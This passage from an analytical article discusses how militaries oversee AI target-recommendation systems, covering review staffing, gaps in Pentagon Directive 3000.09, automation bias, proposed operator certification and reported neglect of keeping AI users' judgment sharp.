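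Reviews hardly slow the approving officer, but they need many investigators. A cell of 20 people who each approve 50 targets a day makes 1,000 approvals a day. If the army reviewed 1 percent of them and each review took one person a full working day, it would need ten full-time investigators for that cell. The people best suited to this work are the civilian-protection staff, whose numbers the US military had reportedly cut.

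### What armed forces now require

American policy sets stricter requirements for weapons than for software that recommends targets. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons calls for regular operator training and realistic testing, according to Ringquist and Thompson. But Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that it does not cover systems that analyse intelligence or generate target recommendations. They blame this neglect on a flawed presumption that such systems preserve human judgment. The directive's training rules therefore do not cover Hallam when she approves a list, though they would if she supervised an armed robot.

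Under the department's January 2026 AI strategy, which Ringquist and Thompson quote, AI would support decisions "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Army doctrine instructs staff to guard against bias, and an April 2025 Army guide to data literacy lists automation bias as one of seven kinds of bias, but neither the warning nor the list gives officers practice at making decisions without AI.

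Outside experts have proposed firmer rules. In April 2025 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommended that operators of decision-support systems in lethal operations pass examinations for a formal qualification, and that units undergo regular certification. It also recommended that an officer in each unit record the system's flaws and users' mistakes, much as the services already report accidents. The examinations would test how well someone operates the system, so an officer could pass without being able to judge a target without it. Adding a section taken without the software would fix this. A February 2026 essay from INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, recommends that military education cover how AI frames the options a commander sees.

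Emelia Probasco, who documented the 20-person Maven cell, returned to the subject in *Foreign Affairs* in August 2026. CSET's notice of the same title, *How AI Could Hollow Out the U.S. Military* (2026), is about how growing AI use affects military decision-making and human judgment. It links this concern to the Pentagon's work to bring more capable systems into training as well as operations. Officers would have to do much of the practice proposed here in training, where they might end up using AI too.

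Defense One found "scant evidence" in March 2026 that the Pentagon was taking steps to keep its AI users sharp, or even monitoring how AI affected them. A former senior official who had helped deploy AI in combat suggested that the urgency of deployment might be the reason. He also guessed that the AI companies had at most one or two people on site to help users. Admiral Pierre Vandier, who leads NATO's work on transforming its forces, told the outlet that people must remain able to critique what AI shows them. Anthropic worried that people might use its model Claude without the training to evaluate its output, and one company official said Anthropic had not validated Claude for compiling target lists.

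The former official also said that commanders use up their prepared targets about two weeks into a conflict and start demanding more. An essay in War on the Rocks argues that operational pressure increasingly leads militaries to treat human judgment as a bottleneck to remove. An army could easily schedule Hallam's 50 minutes of practice in peacetime, but it would probably cancel the practice once its commanders ran short of targets, unless the practice was compulsory, as simulator training already is for American airline pilots.
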